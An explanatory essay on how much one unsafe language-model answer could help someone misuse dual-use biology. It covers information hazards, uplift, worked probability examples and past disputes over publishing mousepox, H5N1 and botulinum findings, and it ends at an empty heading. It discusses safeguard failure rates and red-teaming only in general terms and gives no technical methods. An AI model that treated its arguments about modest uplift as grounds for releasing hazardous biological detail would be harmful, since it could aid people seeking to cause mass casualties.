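# How much a single unsafe answer from a language model matters for dual-use biology

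## Dual-use biology, language models and the claim about a single answer

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge or technique that serves medicine and research but that someone could also use to cause harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of it from published text. Developers train their models to decline some requests in this area, but the training sometimes fails. An unsafe answer is one that the developer meant the model to withhold because it could help someone do serious biological harm. The claim at issue is that a single such answer can bring a person closer to a dangerous capability. Sceptics reply that making a weapon takes materials, practical skill and long work, and that a few paragraphs of text change little.

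### Why the same biology serves vaccines and weapons

To make a vaccine, researchers need to know how a virus enters a cell, which of its parts the immune system recognises, and how it changes so that last year's immunity stops working. Someone who wanted to cause disease would have reason to study the same things. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), written for governments and scientists, therefore applies the term "dual-use" to knowledge, methods and products of peaceful research that others might use to cause harm.

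Nearly all of biology fits that description to some degree, so policymakers also use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern". WHO reserves it for work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that a similar US category also requires the threat to be significant and the consequences broad. Even the narrower category has unclear boundaries. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no clear line separates facts that could only do harm from facts that anyone may safely have, partly because new findings tend to add only a little to what is already public. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many researchers may not notice the dual-use potential of their own work.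 A company that wants its model to sort safe questions from unsafe ones is attempting a task that specialists find hard.

WHO also distinguishes a hazard from a risk. A hazard is anything, including information, that could cause harm. Risk takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An unsafe answer is plainly a hazard, and the dispute is over the size of the risk.

### How a model learns biology, and how an answer differs from a search

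A language model first learns from pretraining data, a large body of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a stretch of text, and a training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the parameters hold many of the regularities in the text, because a model that has captured some virology can better predict the next line of a virology paper. A model can therefore learn biology without anyone setting out to teach it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how the company's Claude models absorb knowledge of protein structures, genetic engineering and virology, among many other subjects, from papers, books and online discussions.

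A language model does not store papers as a library does, so it can explain a subject in words that no paper contains, and it can also make false statements as fluently as true ones.

Someone who searches the web to find out why their bread will not rise might get thirty pages, some of which contradict each other and several of which use bakers' jargon. They have to choose among the pages, learn the jargon and guess which advice fits their own kitchen. A language model does most of this at once. It selects a few likely causes, combines advice from many sources and replaces jargon with ordinary words. When the person writes back that the dough smells sour, it revises the diagnosis.

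The same difference applies in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, accepts that the relevant information is already on the internet. Its concern is how models combine that information, interpret it and tailor it to a particular purpose. Anthropic adds that a website cannot help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI models, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that it makes a stark difference "whether you can just type a question and get all the information synthesized".

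In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an older theoretical reason to take selection seriously. A would-be attacker faces an enormous search over possible ways of doing harm, so drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. It is a good but partial answer to the objection that "it is all on Google anyway", because Bostrom was cataloguing kinds of harm and expressly left aside how common or serious they are.

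Model answers also have weaknesses that search results lack. A web page usually shows who wrote it, while a model's answer may blend a textbook with a forum post without citing either. The people least able to search well are often also the least able to spot a bad answer. Transformer reports that in tests Google and Anthropic ran with biology experts, models generally sped up the experts but confused novices by agreeing too readily with the user, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

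### The basic terms

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. Under this definition, an alarming but false answer from a language model is not an information hazard, and it may even hinder its reader.

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, with what resources, and how the thing being studied could help them. For example, a parent who puts a latch on a kitchen cupboard is planning for a toddler with no tools and two minutes alone, not for a ten-year-old. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a high-level biological example in which a malicious actor uses an AI system to design, produce and release a harmful agent. The paper reports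 no known credible claim that models had suggested previously unknown routes to a weapon. It therefore treats the model's contribution mainly as help with steps on existing routes, and says that how much language models alone help is debated.

That help is called uplift, which is how much better a person can do something with a model than without it. What the person could do without the model is the baseline. Suppose a beginner needs three attempts to bake a decent loaf with a model's help, and would have needed four with a cookbook. The uplift over the cookbook is one attempt saved. It would be much larger if the baseline were a beginner with no instructions.

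Researchers usually take ordinary internet access as the baseline. Anthropic did so in its trials, on the grounds that the internet is the easiest alternative to reach. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written planning exercise with 20 participants, in which the developer compared its new model, Beam, with another available model, Kimi K3. That design is useful for estimating what one more release adds to the models people already have, but it is a poor way to measure what either model adds to a search engine. The developer's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift must therefore rest on evidence other than the difference between the two groups. The internet baseline is also changing, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links.

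Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and find hard to put into written instructions. A baker can tell by touch when dough has had enough kneading, but a recipe that says "knead until smooth" leaves a beginner guessing. Anthropic's description of tacit knowledge in the laboratory includes both skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising the faint visual sign that a reaction has reached the right moment, and knowledge that experienced people could state but nobody wrote into the protocol. A model has a fair chance of supplying the second kind, because fragments of it appear in forums, theses and supplementary notes. Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered pieces in mind without years of experience. This reasoning doesn't extend to manual skills such as keeping a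 pipette steady.

A few more terms recur throughout the subject:

- A *safeguard* is any measure that limits harmful use: automatic filters, checks on accounts, removal of hazardous text from the pretraining data. A *refusal*, in which the model declines a request, is the safeguard that users see most often.
- An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone can run it and alter it, and nobody can recall it.
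- *Proxy knowledge* is knowledge that is not itself hazardous but correlates with knowledge that is, so that researchers can publish tests of it. A driving examiner does much the same in judging from a half-hour in town how someone will cope on a motorway in the rain. Laboratory trials rely on harmless stand-in tasks for a similar reason, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the culturing of low-risk bacteria as an example.
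- A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards.

### Who is asking

The value of an answer depends heavily on who receives it. Lewis and colleagues write that information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or skill to use it. The policy literature tends to discuss four kinds of actor, though the boundaries between them vary from one publication to the next.

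The most familiar actor is the lone novice, a person with little or no laboratory experience, though each study sets its own threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines a novice as someone with basic facilities at home and less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology. Anthropic has instead worried about people with a basic background in science or engineering, who are much more capable. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) judge in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting from AI, and that lack of expertise and the demands of physical work still hold them back.

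A small group can pool skills, money and space, so it has a better chance than one person of turning information into action. It also fits awkwardly into the existing categories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes "moderately capable groups" as having hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level skills and access to sophisticated facilities. Five people with a couple of biology degrees among them would fall somewhere in the wide gap between such a group and one person at home.

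A trained scientist needs few basic facts from a model. Chan and colleagues expect models to give specialists speed, breadth and troubleshooting support, and to help scientists from neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. Scientists inside legitimate laboratories are a particular concern because they may pass identity and authorisation checks that would stop an outsider. States already have so much capability that their relative gain is probably small, although a modest improvement could still matter a lot when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

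Novices are therefore the most likely to learn something new from an answer but the least able to act on it, while specialists can act on it but probably knew it already. If one group is of greatest concern, it may be people between these two levels. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology could benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the matter as an open debate, while most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

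The threat model should also include motive. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so skill alone cannot be enough to cause them. The worry about AI is that many more people have the motive than the skill, and that a capable assistant might shrink that gap. How much a single answer could shrink it is a much narrower question.

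### Three readings of the claim

People who say that one unsafe answer matters can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

**The missing fact.** On this reading, the answer contains something the person needed and could not have found. This is the most dramatic reading and requires the strongest evidence. A model trained on published text will mostly repeat or recombine that text, so the fact usually has to be one that this person could not find, understand or recognise as important. Its value also depends on how many other pieces the person still lacks. Question tests can show that a model produces the fact, but only a comparison with people who try hard to find it using the internet can show that it was out of reach. Other relevant evidence comes from past disputes over publication and from experiments in which researchers remove biology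 from the training data and test what the model can no longer do.

An answer can save effort for someone who could have succeeded without it, either by sparing them a week of reading or by correcting a mistake. Correction is probably more valuable, because people do not search for errors they are unaware of. The natural test is a controlled trial that compares accuracy, time and mistakes between a group working with a model and a group working without one. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring each stage separately, from finding information through planning and troubleshooting to physical work and recovery from failure, because a gain in one stage may not carry over to the next.

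Trials measure the effect of a whole series of exchanges, which limits what they show about a single answer. If people who consult a model for days gain almost nothing, a typical answer gave them almost no help, but a large gain does not show that any one answer was responsible. Averages can also hide a rare decisive answer, which is hard to detect in a small trial. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one Kimi participant accounted for about 85% of that group's combined score, and 20 people are too few to tell whether the cause was the model, the person or luck.

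On this reading, a single unsafe answer matters because it shows that the safeguard failed and may fail again, even if the content of the answer is trivial. Whether more unsafe answers will follow depends on why the first one appeared. Models choose their words partly by chance, so one lapse may be a fluke that nobody can repeat, or it may come from a method that works nearly every time.

How often a safeguard fails affects how many chances a company has to notice misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs twenty unsafe answers and the safeguard fails on one request in ten, independently each time. The person would need about 200 requests on average, and a company that monitors its accounts would have about 200 chances to notice. If the safeguard failed nine times in ten, about 22 requests would be enough. If the person ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the company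 would see none of the requests.

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour, is the obvious source of evidence here, provided that the testers repeat their attempts and report how often they succeed. Records from models in public use can also show what real users tried and whether anyone noticed. Neither method shows how much a long run of answers would help someone. That takes sustained studies with people, which are scarcer than tests of single replies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices on computer-based biology tasks, notes that most earlier biology benchmarks put one query to the model and scored the reply, while earlier trials with people sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

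## When one piece of information changes what someone can do

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle that needs several pieces of information. How much harm one more piece can do depends on which pieces the person already has. It may help a great deal if it is the only piece missing, but it helps little if most of the others are missing too, even if it looks alarming on its own.

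They were writing in 2018, mainly about past disputes over what scientists should publish, but most of their reasoning also applies to chatbots. One difference is that a journal editor must consider every possible reader of an article, whereas a model's answer goes to one person, and the company running the model usually can't see which pieces of information that person already has.

### What makes one piece worth more than another

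Lewis and colleagues consider information high-risk only if it gives someone a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. An answer that repeats the opening paragraph of an encyclopaedia article does not meet this standard for nearly any reader, even if the developer trained the model to decline the question.

Among the pieces of information that pass the test, the one that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because it removes the most difficulty. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it could be an innovation with many uses, or tacit knowledge of how to perform a technique, rather than an experimental result. If the hardest piece is a manual skill, a language model's unsafe answer will almost always supply an easier one instead.

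Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which lie in specifics such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, which lie in a general idea without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it. A vague answer can therefore still be unsafe, although it mostly helps people who could work out the details themselves. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to conceal information can show an adversary what is worth pursuing, which is a reason to keep a model's refusals general.

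Information can also take the place of other resources. A car owner who can't afford a mechanic may manage the repair with a good manual and a free weekend. Lewis and colleagues infer that actors who are short of a resource may gain most from information that substitutes for it, and they regard such information as particularly hazardous. How much money, staff and equipment a project needs depends partly on what the person knows, which weakens the common reply that these are the real barriers.

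It only partly weakens that reply. Lewis and colleagues observe that only a large, state-like actor could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person who learns of a flaw in banking software can exploit it alone. Biology presumably lies somewhere between the two, and much of the argument about language models is about where it falls.

A fact that is easy to find can still matter. Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing easily discovered facts when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since those attackers probably know them already and defenders may benefit. They see more harm when many unskilled actors are likely, because a good number of them would never find the facts unaided. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of specialists and 5% of novices would find some fact within a month. Telling ten specialists would then inform, on average,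 only half a person who would not have found it in that time, while telling 1,000 novices would inform 950. Most of the 950 would still lack the other pieces, so one can infer little about the danger from this number without knowing how hard the rest of the project is.

### A project with five stages

A little arithmetic makes these principles easier to compare. The numbers below are invented, and the stages stand for nothing in particular.

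Suppose a person must pass all five stages of a project, with a 0.5 chance of passing each of the first four and a 0.02 chance of passing the last. If passing one stage does not change the chance of passing another, the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800. Different kinds of help change that chance by very different amounts.

| Change | Chance of finishing | Multiplied by |
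|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.00125 (1 in 800) | 1 |
| One easy stage rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0015 (1 in 667) | 1.2 |
| The hard stage rises from 0.02 to 0.1 | 0.00625 (1 in 160) | 5 |
| Every stage rises by half | about 0.0095 (1 in 105) | about 7.6 |
| All four easy stages become certain | 0.02 (1 in 50) | 16 |

The second and third rows give the main reason to think one answer can matter. Raising the easy stage's chance of success by ten percentage points barely increases the total, while raising the hard stage's chance by eight points multiplies the total by five. This is because the total is multiplied by the stage's new chance divided by its old one. Help with the easy stage can therefore at most double the total, but help with the hard stage could in principle multiply it by 50.

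The last two rows support the opposite view, since modest help at every stage achieves more than the one decisive answer, and thorough help with the easy stages achieves still more. If people benefit from a model in this way, the main concern is a capable assistant used over many weeks, and any single reply is a small part of that. Which pattern is closer to the truth depends on which stages a model helps with. Published text is probably richest on things that many people already do well, so a typical answer seems more likely to help with an easy stage than with the hard one. Biological information is also often incremental, as Lewis and colleagues note, so it can accumulate over answers that are each acceptable on their own.

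If a person cannot complete one of the stages, their overall chance of success is zero, and an answer about another stage doesn't change that. For example, someone with no prospect of obtaining a necessary material will fail however much they read.

The answer multiplies everyone's chance of finishing by the same factor, but the absolute gain depends on how likely the person is to pass the other stages. For the person in the example, the answer about the hard stage adds half a percentage point to the chance of finishing. For someone who always passes the four easy stages, the same answer raises the chance from 2% to 10%, a gain sixteen times as large.

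An answer can also become more dangerous over time. Lewis and colleagues advise judging information by its likely future hazard as well as its present one, because a technique needed for misuse may soon become much cheaper. If technical progress raised the chance of success at each easy stage from 0.5 to 0.8, the answer about the hard stage would add about 3.3 percentage points to the overall chance of success instead of 0.5. Better defences could reduce the risk, but nobody can take back an answer that a user has saved.

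### From one attempt to many

A very small chance of success is usually still very small when multiplied by five, so the multiplier alone isn't enough to decide how worried to be. The risk to the public also depends on how many people try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. This formula is common in risk assessment. *Quantitative Assessment of the Risk of Introduction of Brucellosis From Ethiopia*, a study of livestock imports into Germany, uses it to estimate the chance of infection in a shipment of animals.

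With the invented figures from above, and an answer that lifts the hard stage from 0.02 to 0.1, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% | 0.625% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 11.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,000 | 71.4% | 99.8% |

With one attempt a decade, a success would occur about once every 8,000 years without the answer and once every 1,600 years with it. With ten attempts a year, it would occur about once every 80 years without the answer and once every 16 years with it. The answer makes success five times as frequent in both cases, but only the second case would alarm most governments.

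The right-hand column shows the case where everyone who tries receives the answer, but an unsafe answer that nobody can reproduce would help only one attempt. The model might also change the number of attempts, for instance by making a project look feasible to people who would otherwise have dropped it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with the resources by the share who have the skill, would escape detection and would try, and then by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. Righetti supposes that future AI systems raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, and also help them plan. He estimates that,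 without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

In his central estimate, the number of people able to do the work grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly risk grows about sevenfold, partly because he expects less trained people to be less likely to try. He assumes that fewer than one person in a million in each group would try in a given year, and the result is very sensitive to such guesses. The added risk amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, averaged over many years with no such epidemic and a few with enormous losses.

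Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it, so the two ranges overlap. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% before and 0.6% after. All these figures are for sustained coaching by a hypothetical system, not for a single answer.

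### Where multiplying the stages goes wrong

The chances of success at each stage are almost certainly not independent, because a person who is competent, patient and well funded at one stage will tend to be so at the next.

Among 100 people with the chances used above, fifty pass each easy stage. If those fifty are a random draw each time, about six people pass all four easy stages. If the same fifty pass every time, and they include the two people who can pass the hard stage, then two of the 100 finish. Multiplying the stages gave 1 in 800, which is sixteen times too low for this second case. Here, an answer that lifts one easy stage to 0.6 doesn't change the total, because the ten extra people still fail the other easy stages. An answer that lifts the hard stage to 0.1 still multiplies the total by five, as long as the people it helps are among the fifty. Strong correlation between stages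 therefore makes most answers matter less and a few matter more.

People can also repeat a stage they have failed. If each try has a 2% chance of success, ten independent tries have about an 18% chance of at least one success. But someone who doesn't understand why they failed may keep failing in the same way, so an answer that corrects the misunderstanding could be worth more than its effect on a single try suggests. However, every further try takes time and money and gives other people another chance to notice.

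Some information might remove a stage entirely rather than just make it easier. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a chain of steps that actors of different power (roughly, the resources they command) must pass. Weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones in the model, and the chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve. It is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. When the chain is long, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, though few exist. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

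In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step, and one strong actor has a 0.9 chance. If the route has five steps, the weak actors together produce an expected 0.1 successes and the strong actor about 0.59. If it has three, the weak actors produce 10 and the strong actor about 0.73. Information that shortened the route would therefore change who is dangerous as well as how dangerous they are, though nothing in the model shows that a chatbot's answers shorten it.

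### The objection that information is only one link

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence and found that it did not support the popular alarm about language models. They argue in part that access to information is typically an early stage, and that no harm can follow until somebody makes a physical agent and releases it. That takes specialist training, materials and a well-equipped laboratory. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has a diagram of how biological harm comes about that similarly separates planning from physical work. A chatbot's answer falls on the planning side, even if the person later uses it in physical work.

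Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected information from a language model to success at the later stages, so they asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, not just what models know. They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti estimates that about three times as many people could do the laboratory work without AI help, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, so even the baseline is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

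They also argue that the studies were few and small, and that some did not report their methods in full. One early study with alarming results did not compare the model with the internet. Those that made the comparison found either no statistically significant gain or a minor one of unclear significance.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that any project capable of causing a global catastrophe includes one stage that is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than those before it. In his view, AI does not make that stage easier, and only highly resourced actors who intend harm could pass it. If he is right, most unsafe answers have almost no effect on the risk of such a catastrophe. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the hardest stage, perfect help with every other stage cannot raise its overall chance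 of success above one in a million.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as attributing most of the danger to the many weak actors. Their abstract is closer to his position than he suggests, since they consider powerful actors the more likely perpetrators when the chain is long. Montague acknowledges that his argument is theoretical because empirical data are lacking. It also covers only novel agents with global consequences, and an attack that used a known agent or did less widespread harm could still be terrible.

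Many of the experts Righetti interviewed did not think that, for attacks by individuals, a single technical step blocks every attempt or that removing one would make success certain. Several preferred a "swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of defence has holes and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. Removing one layer raises the risk, though by less if the remaining layers are strong, and the effects of removing several layers multiply. The five-stage example shows the same thing. Information can therefore still be important even if it is only one link in the chain, as Peppin and colleagues argue. Its importance depends on how weak the other links are for the person asking, so the analysis of the whole chain that they propose would have to assess those links too.

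The lack of significant results is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose researchers could test the hard stage of the example directly, with 50 people in each group. They would expect one success without the answer and five with it. If the answer made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. A real fivefold gain could therefore easily be reported as "no significant difference". Such a result wouldn't prove that the gain exists either, and Peppin and colleagues are right that the burden of evidence falls on people who claim a large effect.

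The review by Peppin and colleagues is partly out of date because it covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which current systems far surpass. Later trials have also begun to test people on laboratory tasks as well as planning. Peppin and colleagues drew no conclusions about future models, and wrote that to dismiss the possibility of AI increasing the risk "would be irresponsible". The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts think uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge still make it hard to quantify uplift and set credible baselines.

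How a developer should act in the meantime depends on how it treats uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues hold that doubt about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard can have far larger consequences than overestimating it. This rule is sensible for rare and catastrophic cases, but a model that applied it to every question with some conceivable misuse would refuse much of biology, including questions from people who develop vaccines and treatments. Lewis and colleagues guard against this by asking how much a piece of information would help good actors as well as bad ones. They also consider information that clarifies the size of a hazard very valuable and, like Peppin and colleagues, want better measurements.

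## What past disputes and weapons programmes show about published knowledge

Long before chatbots existed, biologists argued over whether particular findings were too dangerous to share. Lewis and colleagues examined three such disputes, each about a result from legitimate research. Scholars of weapons programmes have studied what people managed to do with written knowledge once they had it. These histories are the closest thing to a record of whether a single disclosure has ever mattered, though the evidence in them is limited.

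### Three disputes over publication

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published an unexpected finding about mousepox. Critics worried that someone might apply it to smallpox, a related virus that killed more people in the twentieth century than all its wars. The Australian government judged that publishing the finding was safer than withholding it, largely because another group might otherwise unintentionally create a more dangerous virus. Opponents replied that the information could only endanger the public.

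Another group at the same institution said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Some security specialists welcomed the paper, though, because it exposed a weakness in existing defences and prompted research to fix it. If experts could have predicted the result, they learned little from the paper, but other people may have learned a good deal, including the officials who plan defences. Lewis and colleagues think that the possible harm was so large, and the finding such a substantial part of the knowledge required, that publication may have needed a stronger justification than usual, but they don't say whether it had one.

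The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about his work on how the virus might come to spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass readily from person to person. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment, submitted one to *Nature*.

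Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* credits the journals' editors with requesting the review, while *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* credits US officials. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against full publication, though it had no legal power to enforce its view. It wanted the journals to leave out details that would help someone repeat the experiments. Under the plan described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, authorised researchers would still have received those details. Fouchier had already described the work in public, so the general idea was known and the board could affect only how much detail readers got.

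Supporters of publication said that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which changes to look for. Opponents feared that the full papers would make a malicious actor's task much easier, and many thought that the scientists should never have done the work. In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for 60 days, a pause that eventually lasted about a year. The board reversed its advice during 2012 (Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014, *Restricted Science*), and both papers were published. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments largely unresolved, because openness helps anyone who would misuse the virus, while secrecy hampers the people who watch for dangerous changes in nature.

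In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin with no existing treatment asked to withhold the genetic data that would normally accompany such a paper, and a journal published their work without it. This precaution also restricted who could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the finding that existing treatment would not work. Some of the danger the researchers had tried to contain therefore did not exist. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure may have done more good than harm.

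Lewis and colleagues record no misuse of any of the three findings, but they studied the decisions and did not trace what readers did afterwards. Even a confirmed absence of misuse would prove little, because if every such disclosure had a 50% chance of leading to misuse, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three did. Two of the findings were published in full, and the one that stayed partly secret turned out to be mistaken in important respects, so there is also almost nothing to compare them with.

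The better examples of information changing what people did concern motive. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. According to Lewis and colleagues, American worry about bioterrorism similarly prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. In both cases the information made a weapons programme seem worth attempting, but did not explain how to make anything.

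### A review system built around papers

The mousepox paper and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States later in 2001 drew policymakers' attention to the misuse of biology, according to *Dual-use decision making*. In 2004 a report by the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma", which led to the category of dual-use research of concern. The government created the NSABB the same year. The board proposed a system of oversight in 2007, but successive administrations had not formally responded when the H5N1 dispute broke out four years later. The White House issued a policy on 29 March 2012, in the middle of that dispute (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

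One reason to review research early is that little can be done later. Under a 1985 presidential directive, American officials could either allow open publication of fundamental research or classify it. Classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The Dutch government tried another route, using export controls on Fouchier's paper. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, journal editors who faced this kind of decision almost always published in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety and security. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute at this stage draws attention to the information in question. They would rather have funders and institutions consider the hazard before the work starts.

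Officials needed a definition to decide which projects to review. The US policy that Lewis and colleagues describe covered a project only if it involved one of seven types of experiment and used an organism from an official list. A laboratory can easily check whether such a rule applies to it, but hazardous work can fall outside any list. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded that the category of "dual use research of concern" had failed in its main purpose, to identify clearly the research that might need extra scrutiny.

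This review system is poorly suited to chatbots. Funders and editors have a proposal or manuscript to read, named scientists to question, and some weeks to do so, whereas a model's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it. The volume is also much greater. The NSABB ruled on two cases in its first ten years, while a popular chatbot answers millions of questions a day. The official categories also cover experiments, so they do not apply to a model that explains old findings.

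A model may also weaken some protections that nobody planned. Scientific papers are full of jargon that outsiders can't follow, and they tend to omit practical know-how. Lewis and colleagues considered using this obscurity deliberately, but warned that it might not last as the literature became more accessible. Chatbots make the literature more accessible by replacing the jargon with ordinary words.

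Parts of the older system carry over. Releasing an open-weight model, much like publishing a paper, is a single decision on behalf of every future user, so it makes sense to review the model beforehand. The NSABB's plan to give full details only to authorised researchers also has a modern counterpart. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet people who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave. Anthropic also diverts most biology and chemistry requests from its Fable model to an older model that it considers safer. Controlling a whole subject avoids the need to judge each answer, but it also affects the many people with harmless questions.

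### Weapons programmes and the limits of written knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks that a hostile reader usually could not act on a published paper, though people on both sides of the publication disputes tended to assume otherwise. In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she argues that information and expertise did not guarantee a programme's success, which also depended on how it organised its work, managed its staff and shared what they learned. She developed the argument in a book of the same name, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed in a roundtable that includes her reply.

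The book compares the American and Soviet programmes with three smaller ones, in Iraq, in South Africa and in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. Her most telling evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed two weapons and sent extensive written instructions to the facilities that were to produce them, but staff there could not make them until the original scientists came and filled the gaps in knowledge by working beside them. For one of the weapons, she writes in Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, production took five years to achieve. Adapting the work to the new site took a further three years of trial and testing.

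She explains this by describing where knowledge is kept. Individuals hold some of it, perhaps without realising. Some is spread across a team, so no member has all of it and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Some lies in an organisation's habits. Little of this knowledge is published. In one of the H5N1 studies, for example, a large team's ten years of preparation and four years of research became an eight-page article. Even an organisation that wrote the documents itself can lose this knowledge. After experienced staff retired, the US nuclear weapons complex faced delays and rising costs when it tried to make a foam it had produced before.

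Even expert readers can struggle to judge a paper without hearing from its authors. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, Ouagrham-Gormley says that the NSABB changed its mind about H5N1 after important details emerged at a World Health Organization meeting of flu researchers. The board had already read the manuscripts, but they didn't contain all the information it needed to assess them.

Secrecy made these problems worse. Covert programmes tended to choose staff for loyalty over skill, keep colleagues apart and punish people who reported bad news, and some Soviet staff falsified their results. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work out of Tokyo for security reasons. Its leader eventually speculated that Americans described biological weapons as easy to make in order to trick terrorists into trying. Freedom from interference did not guarantee progress either. South Africa's programme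 had a great deal of freedom, but by Ouagrham-Gormley's account its director used it for personal gain.

If she is right, the history is strong evidence against the idea that one answer could supply what a project lacks. The Soviet production sites had full documentation, trained staff and the backing of a state, and that still wasn't enough. A novice with a few paragraphs from a chatbot has far less. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because those sites were trying to produce on a scale that no individual would need. Part of what the sites lacked was knowledge, which they got from visiting colleagues over a long period, and no document or single conversation would have replaced those visits.

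### How far five programmes can carry the argument

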